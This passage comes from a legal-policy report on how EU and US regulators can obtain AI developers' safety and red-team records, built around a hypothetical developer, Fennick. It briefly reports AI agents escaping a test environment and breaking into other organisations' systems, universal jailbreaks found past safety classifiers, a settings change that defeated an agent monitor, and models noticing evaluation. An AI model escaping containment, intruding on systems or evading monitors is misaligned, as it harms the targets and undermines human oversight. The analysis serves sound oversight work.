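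The aviation rules mostly protect the pilot or engineer who made the report, while the banking statute and managed access protect the organisation. Pilots who admit a mistake risk their careers, so immunity can affect whether they report it. An airline already has to keep its aircraft safe, and the Southwest case is a reason to be slower to forgive the company than its staff.

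## What regulators can now demand from AI developers

The European Union's approach to AI resembles the rules for aviation and banking. It gives the European Commission very wide access to developers' documents and models, and most of its safeguards apply after officials have the material. The United States has no general supervisor for AI developers. The FTC uses the powers it has over almost any business, and California and New York require developers by law to report to them.

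### Models and systems in European law

The AI Act distinguishes general-purpose models from the AI systems that companies build on them, such as chatbots and software agents. The Commission, through its AI Office, supervises the developers of general-purpose models. It can demand documents from them under Article 91 and test their models under Article 92, but neither article lets officials enter a developer's offices.

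The power to enter comes from Article 75a, which the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) added to the Act. It covers AI systems whose provider, or another company in the same group, also developed the underlying model, and systems that are part of a very large online platform or search engine. National authorities remain responsible for some sensitive systems, including those for critical infrastructure and some that banks and police forces provide.

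Fennick sells access to a model, and a customer used it to build the agent that broke into the clinic. The customer is therefore normally the provider of that system and answers to a national authority. The AI Office could demand Fennick's documents and test its model, but the break-in alone would not let it inspect Fennick's offices under Article 75a. It could inspect them if Fennick also sold its own chat assistant and the Office wanted to check it. The Office could probably use anything it found there as evidence about the model too, because it may use the information it collects for any purpose of the AI Act, but for nothing else.

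### Documents and tests

The AI Office receives many safety records without demanding them. According to the European Commission, developers use the online platform EU SEND to file serious incident reports, the safety frameworks that describe how they manage risk, and reports on individual models. The AI Office has also held technical discussions with developers since 2025. The Commission calls them a "first tool of choice" for assessing compliance and plans to continue them now that it can impose fines.

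For privilege, these friendly discussions may be riskier than formal demands, because a developer that shows officials its lawyers' advice there has volunteered it.

A request under Article 91 must state its legal basis, its purpose, the information required, the deadline and the possible fines. The scientific panel, made up of independent experts who advise the AI Office, can prompt a request by showing that it needs the information for its work. A developer's lawyers may send the answer, but under the European Commission's text of the article, the developer remains fully responsible if the answer is incomplete or misleading. If Fennick's lawyers left the hospital test out of the reply, Fennick would risk a fine.

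If the documents are not enough, the AI Office can evaluate the model itself. According to the European Commission's *Article 92* page, it can also do so to investigate systemic risks, meaning risks from the most capable models that could affect the whole EU. The Office must first consult the European Artificial Intelligence Board, which represents the member states. It may also discuss internal testing and safeguards with the developer before asking for access to the model.

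The implementing regulation of July 2026 lists what that access may include. Evaluators can ask for source code and weights, for use of the infrastructure that hosts the model, and for the ability to inspect and change the model's state while it is running. The developer must remove technical restrictions that would materially impede the evaluation. The Commission's decision must specify the access required and the deadline, and the access must suit the purpose of the evaluation.

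The Commission can also require the developer to switch off any logging that would record the Commission's access to the model, but only as far as the integrity and confidentiality of the evaluation require. A developer that could read the evaluators' prompts would learn what they suspected, and could prepare its answers or adjust the model before the next test.

But switching off the logs makes mistakes harder to find. If evaluators with the same access as Fennick's engineers opened a folder of legal advice on a shared server while the logs were off, Fennick might never learn of it. The regulation covers access to the model, so Fennick could argue that logging should continue on its document servers. Fennick would be wise to move its lawyers' files elsewhere before the evaluation starts. An independent third party could also keep a sealed log for a court to open if a dispute arose, though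 the regulation does not provide for this.

The Commission can have independent experts carry out the evaluation. When assessing their independence, it must consider any contracts they had with the developer or its competitors over at least the previous 12 months. The experts must keep what they see confidential and maintain proper security. The developer can object to an expert's appointment, but only the Commission can end it.

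In urgent cases the Commission can order interim measures, such as keeping the model off the market, before it opens formal proceedings. It can do this if it sees a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest and finds on an initial assessment that the developer has broken the Act.

### The first requests, in August 2026

The Commission's powers over general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2026. According to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), models on the market before August 2025 generally have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

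The first requests went out within a month, most likely on 24 August. Mätzler, whose firm represents some of these developers in the EU, gives that date in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (GPAI stands for general-purpose AI). Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August, but Borak (2026), in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, had already reported a Commission spokesman's confirmation on 26 August. The Commission confirmed the requests again on 1 September.

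The requests followed several incidents that summer. Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026) reports that in mid-July an autonomous agent running on two OpenAI models left its test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. Later that month, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had broken into the computer systems of three organisations during testing.

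More than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia received requests. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, later said that about ten developers of the most advanced models had been asked about safety, and about 20 other companies about copyright and training data. She confirmed that OpenAI, Anthropic and some Chinese companies had received requests, according to TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*. The safety questions covered protection against model theft, access for outside evaluators, what developers had done about the evaluators' advice, and monitoring after release, according to Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act enforcement starts with AI lab security requests*.

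In October Virkkunen told Reuters that she was assessing the replies. The story, published by Anews as *EU tech chief says bloc well equipped to fend off rogue AI* (2026), put the possible fines at up to 7% of worldwide turnover. That is the Act's ceiling for prohibited uses of AI, while the ceiling for developers of general-purpose models is 3%.

It is less clear whether the companies had to answer. Mätzler reports that the documents were titled "Simple request for information", and TecnoAndroid's *AI Act, la Commissione UE scrive a oltre 30 aziende di IA* reports that the Commission's spokesman used similar words. Under Article 75a, which covers AI systems, answering a simple request is voluntary. But Article 91 requires the developer to supply the information, without distinguishing between voluntary and compulsory requests, and the Act allows a fine for failing to do so. Mondaq describes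 Article 91 requests as legally binding.

If Fennick sent the Commission a privileged email in response to a "simple request", the clinic's lawyers could cite that wording in an American court to argue that Fennick had sent it voluntarily and waived the privilege. Fennick would answer that Article 91 had left it no choice. It would be safer if it asked the Commission, before sending anything, to state in writing that the request is compulsory.

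The title also affects whether a company can go to court. When the AI Office makes a formal demand about an AI system, it must tell the company that it can ask the Court of Justice to review the decision. Article 91 does not require this notice. The EU treaties let a company challenge a Commission act that binds it, so a developer could still try, but it would first have to show that a document labelled "simple" was binding.

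### Inspections of AI systems

The AI Office can inspect a company on site or remotely. It must tell the company the subject and purpose of the investigation, the possible fines and the right to have the decision reviewed, and it must inform the national authority beforehand. The Office needs reasonable grounds to suspect a breach before it can open a formal investigation, but it can inspect and use its other powers without opening one, either on its own initiative or after a complaint.

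The Office can also order a company to give it access to an AI system, explain how the system works and keep all the data and documents needed to check compliance. The order to keep records may be especially useful, because the Office can issue it long before it sends inspectors.

The law of the country where a developer's office is determines whether officials need a judge's permission to enter, but the AI Office may apply for permission as a precaution even where it is not required. The judge checks only that the planned coercive measures are neither arbitrary nor excessive, and can ask the AI Office to explain its suspicion.

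As in competition raids after *Roquette*, the judge cannot review whether the inspection is necessary or demand anything from the AI Office's file. If the Office's suspicion rests on a misread red-team transcript, the judge may see only the Office's description of it.

Article 75a also limits officials to the company's premises, land and property in the EU, so they could visit Fennick's Paris office but not its headquarters in California. The article does not mention the homes of directors and staff, which EU competition law lets officials inspect only with a judge's approval.

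The passage on judicial authorisation covers only on-site inspections of premises, land or property, which leaves a bigger gap for remote inspections. If officials connected to Fennick's servers from Brussels, that passage would not require them to get a judge's authorisation, even if they read the same files they could have copied in Paris. The July 2026 judgment on the Portuguese emails suggests that this can be lawful if a court can fully review everything afterwards. The judgment's rule on employees' own devices should still apply to remote inspections.

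### The Act's own safeguards

Article 78, reproduced on Mishcon de Reya's *Article 78* page, requires authorities to limit the information they collect, keep it secure, and protect trade secrets and source code. These duties extend to everyone involved in applying the Act, including the experts who evaluate models. But Article 78 does not override duties to provide information under national criminal law. It also lets the Commission share confidential information with regulators outside the EU if they have agreed to protect it adequately.

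Article 75d protects a company's rights of defence during a case about an AI system. A company facing a finding against it can see the AI Office's file, under terms that protect other companies' business secrets, but not the Office's internal documents or its correspondence with national authorities. The Office may still disclose whatever it needs to prove an infringement, and it must publish its final decisions, taking account of confidential information.

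The rules for model developers are more detailed. A developer that has received preliminary findings gets every document the findings mention, with secrets redacted. Its outside lawyers, economists and technical experts can normally see the whole file unredacted if the Commission knows their names and they agree not to share it. No employee of the developer, including its in-house lawyers, can have this access. This is meant to keep one developer's secrets from another, and it treats outside counsel as safer recipients, much as *Akzo* did when it limited privilege to them.

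Both groups of companies also have the procedural rights in the EU's general product-safety regulation. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 94* page shows that these rights extend to model developers, and Article 75d extends them to companies whose systems the Office supervises. An authority must give exact reasons for a measure and, except in urgent cases, allow at least ten working days for comments before it acts. These rights help companies facing a recall or a restriction, but they can hardly apply to a surprise inspection, because ten days' notice would defeat its purpose.

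An investigation can also end without any court considering how officials got the records. A company under investigation over an AI system can offer commitments, which the Office can make binding before it closes the case. Most companies will prefer this to years of litigation over a few emails, so courts may not settle some questions about the Office's powers for a long time.

### Where privilege comes from under the AI Act

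None of these provisions mentions legal privilege. Article 75a lets officials examine and copy "books, data and other material", and Article 91 lets the Commission request "any additional information". The implementing regulation protects only business secrets and other confidential information.

A company must therefore rely on the Charter and the Court's general case law. Recital 33 of the amending regulation states that the AI Office must comply with the Charter when exercising any of its powers. Recitals, which introduce and explain a law, help courts interpret it but do not create rights by themselves. That limit makes little difference here, because the Charter binds the Commission anyway, whether it is dealing with a model or a system.

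The Charter should therefore protect advice from an independent lawyer qualified in the EEA, as it did in the Belgian and Luxembourg tax cases. The Luxembourg ruling was not limited to tax, which appears to weaken any argument the Commission could make that an AI investigation is different because those cases concerned national laws on tax advice. After *Akzo*, advice from in-house lawyers does not have the same support.

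Recital 33 also protects companies by barring the AI Office from using a general power to avoid the conditions that the Act attaches to a specific one. The Office has the general powers of a national product-safety authority, including a power to enter premises that is not subject to Article 75a's detailed conditions. If a national judge refused permission for an inspection, the Office could not send officials to the same building under the general power. Where the Act sets no special conditions, the Office may use its general powers as they stand.

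A right to withhold a letter is weaker without a procedure for deciding disputes about it. Neither Articles 75a to 75d nor the implementing regulation provides for the sealed envelopes and hearing officer that the Commission uses in competition cases. Fennick could describe the letter, offer a sealed copy and ask for a formal decision that it could challenge in court, as companies did in competition cases before the current procedure existed. The AI Office would be sensible to agree, because under *Akzo* merely seizing a protected document can breach privilege. The Commission could solve the problem by publishing a procedure modelled on the one it uses in competition cases.

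### Outside evaluators

Many of the most useful safety records come from outside evaluators, who are neither the developer's employees nor its lawyers. Developers hire them to test models before and after release, and the Commission asked about their work in its first requests. In June 2026 the AI Office invited experts to advise it on how independent and qualified these evaluators should be (European Commission, *Call for participants*, 2026).

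An outside evaluator's report is unlikely to be privileged in the EU. The evaluator is not a lawyer, and developers usually hire evaluators to find out whether a model is safe. If the test also informs the decision to release the model, it was not done exclusively to get an outside lawyer's advice, as privilege would require.

Article 91 covers requests to developers, not to evaluators that only test models for others. The Commission can therefore ask Fennick for the evaluator's report, but it cannot use Article 91 to make the evaluator hand over notes it never sent to Fennick. This gives developers an incentive to ask for a short report and leave the details with the evaluator. The Commission could respond by testing the model itself or asking Fennick to obtain the notes.

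The FTC can send a civil investigative demand to anyone who may hold relevant material, including Fennick's evaluator. A confidentiality agreement with Fennick would not let the evaluator refuse. If Fennick's lawyers had commissioned the tests to prepare for a lawsuit, the evaluator's notes might be protected as work product, but Fennick would need to learn of the demand in time to claim that protection. Its contract should therefore require the evaluator to notify it promptly of any demand, where the law allows.

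### The FTC's demands

The FTC's demands to Anthropic and OpenAI in October 2026 rested on the general ban on unfair or deceptive practices, not on any AI statute. In a deception case, the agency compares what a company told the public with what was true. If Fennick's website promised that its model would refuse to help with hacking, the hospital test and messages showing who had read it would be important evidence.

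Under the FTC's rules, a company that wants to withhold material as privileged must make its claim by the date the material is due and attach a log of everything it withholds. Each entry identifies the document, its authors and recipients, and the factual basis for the claim. The lawyer who supervised the review must attest to the log. FTC staff can agree to a simpler log, and they have reason to do so when a demand covers hundreds of thousands of messages.

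A company may withhold or redact a document only as far as needed to protect the privileged part. If it withholds documents without a proper log, it has not complied with the demand.

The rules also require FTC staff to return, set aside or destroy privileged documents that a company sent by mistake, once the company points out the error. Staff may not use the documents until the dispute is resolved. The European AI rules contain nothing equivalent, so the FTC's procedure protects a developer's legal advice better. However, the FTC can demand more of the company's other records with less explanation.

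### California, New York and Congress

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026. It applies to developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, and imposes most of its duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers must publish a framework explaining how they assess and limit catastrophic risks. When they release a new model, they must publish summaries of their risk assessments and state how much outside evaluators were involved.

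Large developers must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the catastrophic risks from using their models internally, normally every three months. All developers above the computing threshold must report a critical safety incident to the office within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell a suitable authority within 24 hours. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation from large developers.

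The law defines a critical safety incident narrowly. The definition includes a loss of control over a model that causes death or injury, and harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. The clinic break-in would probably not qualify unless a patient was harmed. The federal reporting mandate announced in October 2026 seems more likely to cover the break-in.

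SB 53 treats secrecy sensibly. A developer can redact what it publishes to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It must describe and justify its redactions as far as those concerns permit, and keep the unredacted information for five years. Incident reports and internal-use summaries are exempt from the state's public records law. That exemption covers only public records requests, so a court could still order a developer to produce its own copies in a lawsuit.

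SB 53 gives California no power to inspect a developer or audit its tests. To see the records behind a published summary, the attorney general would have to subpoena them under the office's general powers, and the company could then claim privilege as usual. The law instead relies partly on employees, protecting certain staff who report catastrophic dangers or violations and requiring large developers to give them an anonymous way to raise concerns internally.

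New York's RAISE Act comes into force on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after agreeing to changes that brought it closer to California's law. Large developers will have to publish information about their safety measures and report safety incidents to the state within 72 hours of determining that they have occurred. A new office in the Department of Financial Services, which also supervises New York's banks and insurers, will oversee the developers. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

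A 72-hour reporting deadline gives a developer little time to decide whether an event legally counts as an incident. Its lawyers may still be collecting facts, and its first report may contain statements it later regrets. The developer could write the report from an ordinary engineering log and have its lawyers analyse the event in separate documents. If the lawyers' notes are the only record, the developer will have to choose between an inadequate report and one that discloses what it hoped to keep privileged.

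Congress has not given any agency a general power to inspect AI developers. A House bill, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), addresses audits, access and confidentiality, but it is not law. If it is not enacted before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, it will lapse and would have to be reintroduced to proceed.

### One European and one American demand to Fennick

Suppose Fennick's model is among the most capable, and both regulators write to the company after the clinic break-in. The Commission uses Article 91 to ask for all records of tests involving attacks on hospitals, and of Fennick's decisions about reporting them. The FTC sends a civil investigative demand for the same material. Fennick's lawyers are American unless stated otherwise.

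| Record | Commission request | FTC demand |
|---|---|---|
| Red-team transcript | Produce | Produce |
| Engineer's email to in-house counsel | Object, then probably produce | Withhold and log |
| Outside lawyer's memo | Withhold if the lawyer is qualified in the EEA; otherwise probably produce | Withhold and log |
| Consultant's report on the break-in | Probably produce | Claim work product, with an uncertain result |
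| Researchers' chat | Produce if the Commission needs it to assess compliance | Produce, with any legal advice redacted |

The transcript is the easiest record to classify, but it may be awkward to send. Under the implementing regulation, the Commission treats a document as not received if it contains "viruses, malware or other threats". Fennick's transcript contains working code for breaking into a hospital's scheduling system. The code is probably harmless as plain text, but an automatic scanner might still reject the transcript. The Commission would then have to tell Fennick and give it time to correct the problem, perhaps by agreeing on another format. If Fennick removed the code without asking, it could be fined for giving an incomplete answer.

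Fennick's best chance of narrowing the Commission's request is to contest the demand for the chat. It could argue that a record of four researchers disagreeing about a release date is not necessary for assessing compliance. But the Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce systemic risks, and the chat shows whether people at Fennick thought it had done so. The FTC would have an even easier case, because it needs to show only that the chat is reasonably relevant to its inquiry.

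The Commission would ask whether Fennick had the consultant's report written exclusively to get advice from an outside lawyer, and Fennick would probably lose that argument. The FTC, and eventually an American judge, would ask whether Fennick would have commissioned much the same report without expecting a lawsuit. Fennick might win that argument if it could show the FTC a separate engineering report on the break-in, but the FTC would then have most of the facts anyway.

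The engineer's email shows how the US and EU systems can conflict. The FTC would probably see it only as an entry in a privilege log, while the European Commission would have it as evidence of whether Fennick understood its duty to report. Article 78 would then allow the Commission to share the email with the FTC if the two had a suitable confidentiality arrangement.

Fennick would then have to persuade the FTC, or a judge, that the email was still privileged in the United States, so it should object before producing it in Europe. It could also ask the Commission not to pass the email on, but Article 78 leaves that decision to the Commission.

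## Whether AI safety and red-team records should have similar safeguards

Under present law, Fennick would have to give both regulators its red-team transcript and probably its researchers' chat. Legislators considering whether to change that have four decisions to make, which people often confuse: whether a regulator may see a record, whether it needs permission first, how it must store the record, and what it may use the record for. For example, a developer's fear that rivals will read a test log is a good reason to require secure storage, but not to keep the log from the regulator.

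### The case for more protection

The oldest argument for safeguards is that engineers will write less candidly if they expect regulators to read what they write. Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, propose that independent evaluators work inside developers' offices with access like an employee's. They accept that staff might censor themselves, or move sensitive discussions to channels the evaluators cannot see, but offer no measurements. Judges have been guessing about this effect since *Bredice*, and the Danish aviation figures do not isolate it. For AI developers, the effect is plausible but unproven.

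The candour argument also applies to only some records. Software saved Fennick's red-team transcript automatically, and a tester who wrote vague prompts to protect the company would be doing the test badly. Candour matters much more in the researchers' chat, but even there, the researchers may fear a regulator less than their own managers. Charnock and colleagues note that employees may tell on-site evaluators about concerns they have not raised with management, so outside readers could increase candour. The four researchers would probably benefit most from a rule like the one for European pilots, which stops employers from punishing staff for what they report. That rule limits how people use a record but does not keep it confidential.

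A second argument is that red-team records describe usable attacks and could leak. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) report in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* that Anthropic and OpenAI gave British and American government testers non-public versions of the classifiers that screen their models' conversations. The testers found several ways past them, including universal jailbreaks, prompts that defeat a model's safeguards on almost any subject. A hacker could have used those findings until the companies fixed the flaws.

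The same episode also supports access, because the companies used the testers' findings to strengthen their safeguards. The risk of a leak justifies rules on storage. For example, a regulator could read Fennick's transcript at Fennick's office, or take a copy without the working code and return if it needed the rest. A legal right to withhold the transcript would not make Fennick's own copy harder to steal.

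The best-supported argument for similar safeguards is that records given to one authority reach other people, as Qwest's did, but it applies only to records that were already privileged. *Operational Agency* (2026), a paper on legal responsibility for harm by AI systems, treats safety logs and internal risk scores as material that plaintiffs can demand in a lawsuit, much like manufacturers' internal safety documents. If that is right, the clinic's lawyers can get the transcript from Fennick whether or not a regulator has a copy. A rule that giving records to a regulator does not waive privilege would help protect the outside lawyer's memo and perhaps the consultant's report.

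Charnock and colleagues, citing the Capital One case, warn that a developer that shares board minutes and incident reports with evaluators may later be compelled to disclose them. But Capital One lost mainly because of its reasons for commissioning the report at issue, so the case is poor evidence that sharing a document exposes it to disclosure.

Disclosure to rivals is a separate worry. xAI, the maker of the Grok models, raised it in a lawsuit over AB 2013, a California law that since January 2026 has required developers to publish summaries of their training data. According to Sokhansanj (2026), in *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*, xAI argues that the law violates the Fifth Amendment by taking its trade secrets without compensation and the First Amendment by forcing it to speak.

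The Supreme Court treats trade secrets as property, and it asks whether the owner could reasonably have expected confidentiality when it developed the information. AB 2013 covers models released as far back as 2022, before the law existed, which helps xAI. But OpenAI and Anthropic have already published general summaries. If California accepts those, xAI would probably have to show that its summary would reveal more than theirs do.

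The property claim is weaker still against a confidential demand from a regulator, because a secret keeps most of its commercial value if only officials bound to secrecy read it. Sokhansanj notes that redaction rules like SB 53's reduce the risk of such claims. The speech claim could do more damage. Courts usually apply a lenient test to laws that make companies disclose uncontroversial facts, and xAI wants them to confine that test to advertising and sales. If xAI succeeded, the safety frameworks that California and New York require developers to publish would be in doubt too. Requiring Fennick to hand over an existing transcript in confidence is much further from compelled speech.

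Finally, developers can argue that they deserve the protection other companies get. For the most part they already have it, since privilege and the Fourth Amendment apply to them too. Equal treatment might well mean more outside access to their records. Charnock and colleagues list nuclear power, banking, meat production and drug manufacturing among the industries that have on-site reviews. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue in *Frontier AI Auditing* that AI systems face less rigorous outside scrutiny than consumer products, company accounts and food supply chains. Developers do have a fair complaint in Europe, where the AI rules lack the sealed-envelope procedure used in competition cases.

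### The case against

A developer's own records are often the main evidence of a risk. In March 2026 METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, sent one employee to Anthropic for three weeks to attack some of the systems that monitor the company's internal AI agents. Charnock and colleagues report that changing a single setting made one of these systems misclassify an agent's activity, which greatly reduced the chance that anyone would monitor it. METR called the flaw "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure, and someone testing only the public model could not have found it.

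A finished model may also show little of how it developed. While OpenAI was training o3, the share of cases in which the model wrote that it might be under evaluation rose from 2% to more than 20%. A model can later learn to omit such remarks, and then only its training records would show the change.

Outsiders often cannot recreate these records. In July and August 2026, METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, investigated the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's models. They worked at OpenAI for six days but could not question the model involved or look directly at the infrastructure data. They had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable. They depended on the transcripts OpenAI gave them, and had to ask for a fuller set. A regulator could repeat Fennick's hospital test, but Fennick has since fixed the model, and a new test would not show what the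 company knew before release. *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI* (Germer, 2026) argues that without records made at the time and truly independent verification, oversight begins too late.

There is also good evidence that protection gives companies an incentive to route work through lawyers. Apple had to withdraw many of its privilege claims, and some hospitals used their protected reporting system to keep required records from regulators. A new privilege for red-team records would give developers a reason to classify every test with embarrassing results as red-teaming.

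Something similar can happen with technology. *Anti-Regulatory AI* (Yew and Judge, 2025) describes how tools that companies present as protecting users can also keep data from regulators. For example, a company that encrypts messages so that it cannot read them avoids the cost of answering official requests for them. In a consultation on the draft AI Act, Google told the EU that prioritising privacy-enhancing technologies would make it difficult to give authorities direct access to datasets. Yew and Judge do not argue that such tools necessarily fail to protect people, and their examples do not prove what the companies intended. The same caution applies to a legal privilege, which could both encourage candour and hide evidence.

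The remaining objection to these safeguards is that they cause delay. LifeLabs' privilege claims held up a regulator's report for more than four years, while Brundage and colleagues think an audit of an AI system can become misleading within days or weeks. There is good evidence that privilege disputes cause delay, but only a reasonable inference that such a delay would leave a dangerous model in use. Emergency powers, such as the European Commission's interim measures, let regulators act before they have every record. Regulators still need some evidence to use these powers, so quick access matters most for records that nobody could plausibly call privileged.

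### Ordinary privilege and a neutral reviewer

If legislators do nothing, ordinary privilege will remain the main ground for withholding safety records. Nobody appears to have proposed this as the best arrangement for AI, although lawyers who advise developers to commission tests through counsel take it for granted. It protects legal advice well, at least in the United States, and in principle it lets regulators get the facts. It is weakest at correcting errors, because the developer makes the first decision about what to withhold.

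A neutral reviewer would correct more of these errors. The developer would hand over everything it did not dispute and send the rest, sealed, to a judge or an independent lawyer, who would have a short deadline to decide. Investigators would not see the lawyer's memo, and the developer would not make the final decision on the consultant's report. The reviewer would still depend on the developer to disclose that a document existed, so regulators would need to check samples of the records the developer had not listed.

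Nobody appears to have proposed this exact procedure for AI investigations. Brundage and colleagues come closest. They propose independent mediation when a developer and its auditor disagree about the scope or burden of a request, so that the dispute does not delay the audit. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill on the most capable models, also provides for a review, but only of what a developer has redacted from a published report. The reviewer would be the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, who would also run the rest of the scheme. That is acceptable for trade secrets but would not work for legal advice, because the regulator would be reading the advice.

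The main drawback is the time required, since a developer could send the reviewer thousands of doubtful claims. Charging the developer for claims the reviewer rejects would discourage this.

### Permission before entry

Legislators could require a judge's approval before officials enter a developer's premises, as American law does for chemical-weapons inspections when the owner refuses entry. Nobody appears to have proposed this for AI developers. A warrant requirement would make officials explain their suspicion and limit what they could search. It would not cover written demands, which regulators use far more often, so it would not protect most safety records. Courts would still have to catch any errors in the warrant application during a later review.

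An emergency exception is necessary but could be narrow. If officials had reason to think Fennick was deleting its logs, they could enter and secure the server, then wait for a judge's approval before reading anything. This would extend the Court of Justice's approach for employees' phones to AI developers' logs.

Restricting a dangerous model would be a faster way to deal with the emergency than searching the developer's office. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office explains that a provisional order would last up to 45 days, and that the Secretary could skip the usual notice if the danger left no time for it. The developer could then ask for a quick hearing, at which the Secretary would have to justify the order. This power would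 give officials less reason to search an office without first asking a judge.

### Free access with limits on use

The most open design would let the regulator read almost everything, restrict what it could do with the material, and provide that sharing a privileged document with the regulator does not waive privilege against anyone else. Banking and aviation law each contain part of this design. For AI, Charnock, Moreno and colleagues propose that developers publish summaries about the models they use internally and give sensitive details to regulators and trusted third parties through secure channels. Their proposal mainly covers who sees the information and how they keep it safe.

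The FRONTIER Act also includes only some of these safeguards. Its verification provisions would let the Under Secretary and the Attorney General see outside assessors' full reports and supporting materials on request, and would exempt whatever reaches the Under Secretary from freedom-of-information requests. They would not preserve privilege or restrict how officials use the material in enforcement. The Attorney General, who could seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation for each day it continues, could read the same papers as the safety regulator. Nobody appears to have proposed combining free access, limits on use and no waiver of privilege for AI.

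This design does best on access to the facts and worst on protecting legal advice, because limits on use cannot help once an official has read the lawyer's memo. The no-waiver rule should therefore cover papers a developer chooses to share, but should not require it to share its lawyers' advice. Errors would also be hard to detect unless the regulator kept a log of who opened which file.

Limits on the use of safety records should follow the approach aviation mostly uses, which protects individuals who report problems in good faith but leaves the company answerable for how it responds. If nothing in Fennick's test logs could ever count against the company, it could escape liability by writing its failures down.

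### Accredited auditors

Brundage and colleagues propose that independent auditors check developers' claims about safety and security. The auditors could see model internals, incident reports, meeting notes and decision logs, and could interview staff. They would handle the most sensitive material under confidentiality agreements, on the developer's premises or on monitored devices. The developer could not watch their tests. If a company refused access without adequate justification, the auditors would draw adverse conclusions, as financial auditors do. A valid privilege claim should count as adequate justification, since otherwise the rule would penalise a company for consulting a lawyer.

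The proposal describes four levels of assurance. At the lowest level, auditors take a company's statements largely at face value, and Brundage and colleagues very loosely estimate the cost at $300,000 to $600,000. At the second, auditors spend months gathering their own evidence, for perhaps $1 million or more. They could discover that a company had reported only its favourable test results, but might miss a long-running effort to conceal something. The two highest levels are meant to catch deliberate deception, but Brundage and colleagues do not think they are feasible yet. With today's methods, an auditor would probably notice if Fennick had broken its own release policy, but might not find a transcript that Fennick had deliberately hidden.

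Auditors would protect secrets well because few people would see the raw records. The company's board and executives, and sometimes regulators, would receive the full report, and the public would get a summary. That may be enough for routine supervision, but not for investigating the clinic break-in, when investigators would need the transcript itself and evidence of who had read it. Auditing can therefore add to a regulator's power to demand records but is a poor replacement for it.

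Brundage and colleagues want an oversight body to correct auditors' mistakes, modelled on the one that supervises the auditors of American listed companies and with power to withdraw accreditation. They also want a carefully limited legal protection for auditors who act in good faith, since the threat of lawsuits might keep auditors away from the riskiest systems. The main weakness is that an auditor chosen and paid by the developer has a reason to keep the developer happy, and Brundage and colleagues say that finding another way to pay auditors is urgent.

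The FRONTIER Act would put a version of this into law. Developers with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of AI spending over three years would have to hire a licensed verification organisation, which would report to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time, at least every six months. Developers would have to give the organisation unredacted records, but could impose reasonable security rules to protect trade secrets.

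The verifier would not shield a developer's records from the government. It must retain its supporting materials for at least five years, and officials could ask for them, so a developer would want it to copy as little as possible. The bill would protect licensed verifiers from most lawsuits over a catastrophe, but its verification provisions would not stop the clinic's lawyers from subpoenaing a verifier's papers. Charnock and colleagues suggest that evaluators promise to warn the developer of any such demand and seek a protective order. Those promises are useful, but a private contract cannot override a valid subpoena.

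Industry and safety advocates have disagreed about outside audits. ArentFox Schiff's *House GAAIA Discussion Draft Proposes Federal AI Governance Framework* (2026) describes an earlier draft that would have required audits at least twice a year for developers with revenue above $500 million. Patrick Hedger of NetChoice, a technology trade group, said in June that the draft's audits and data-sharing "could risk entrepreneurs' trade secrets and private records", according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026). Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI Action, a safety group, said it would be riskier not to use outside verifiers. Neither remark came with evidence. Hedger's worry about storage and onward disclosure is reasonable, and the bill's security rules partly address it.

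The bill's supporters include Fathom (2026), a non-profit that developed and promoted the licensed-verifier model, and Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation, who likes that the bill does not write detailed technical standards into law. The largest developers seem fairly comfortable with outside access, at least on terms they choose. Charnock and colleagues report that the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI have committed to hosting embedded evaluators. Saxena (2026) reports in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that Representative Jay Obernolte, one of the bill's sponsors, hoped in September 2026 for a committee hearing in November.

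### The designs applied to Fennick's records

The table assumes that the Commission or the FTC requests each record in writing, so it leaves out prior authorisation, which would matter only if officials came to Fennick's offices. For the free-access design, it assumes that Fennick may still withhold its outside lawyers' advice.

| Record | Ordinary privilege only | Neutral reviewer | Free access with limits on use | Accredited auditor |
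|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red-team transcript | Regulator reads it | Regulator reads it | Regulator reads it under strict storage rules | Auditor reads it at Fennick; regulator may see only the findings |
| Engineer's email | Fennick withholds it in the US, probably not in Europe | Reviewer decides under local law | Regulator reads it; nobody may punish the engineer for it | Auditor can interview the engineer instead |
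| Outside lawyer's memo | Fennick withholds it, if the lawyer qualifies | Reviewer confirms the claim | Fennick may share it without waiver | Auditor does not need it |
| Consultant's report | Uncertain in the US; regulator probably reads it in Europe | Reviewer decides and may release the factual parts | Regulator reads it without waiver towards the clinic | Auditor reads it; the clinic may seek the auditor's copy |
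| Researchers' chat | Regulator reads it, apart from legal advice | Reviewer checks the redactions | Regulator reads it; nobody may punish the researchers for it | Auditor reads relevant messages and interviews the researchers |

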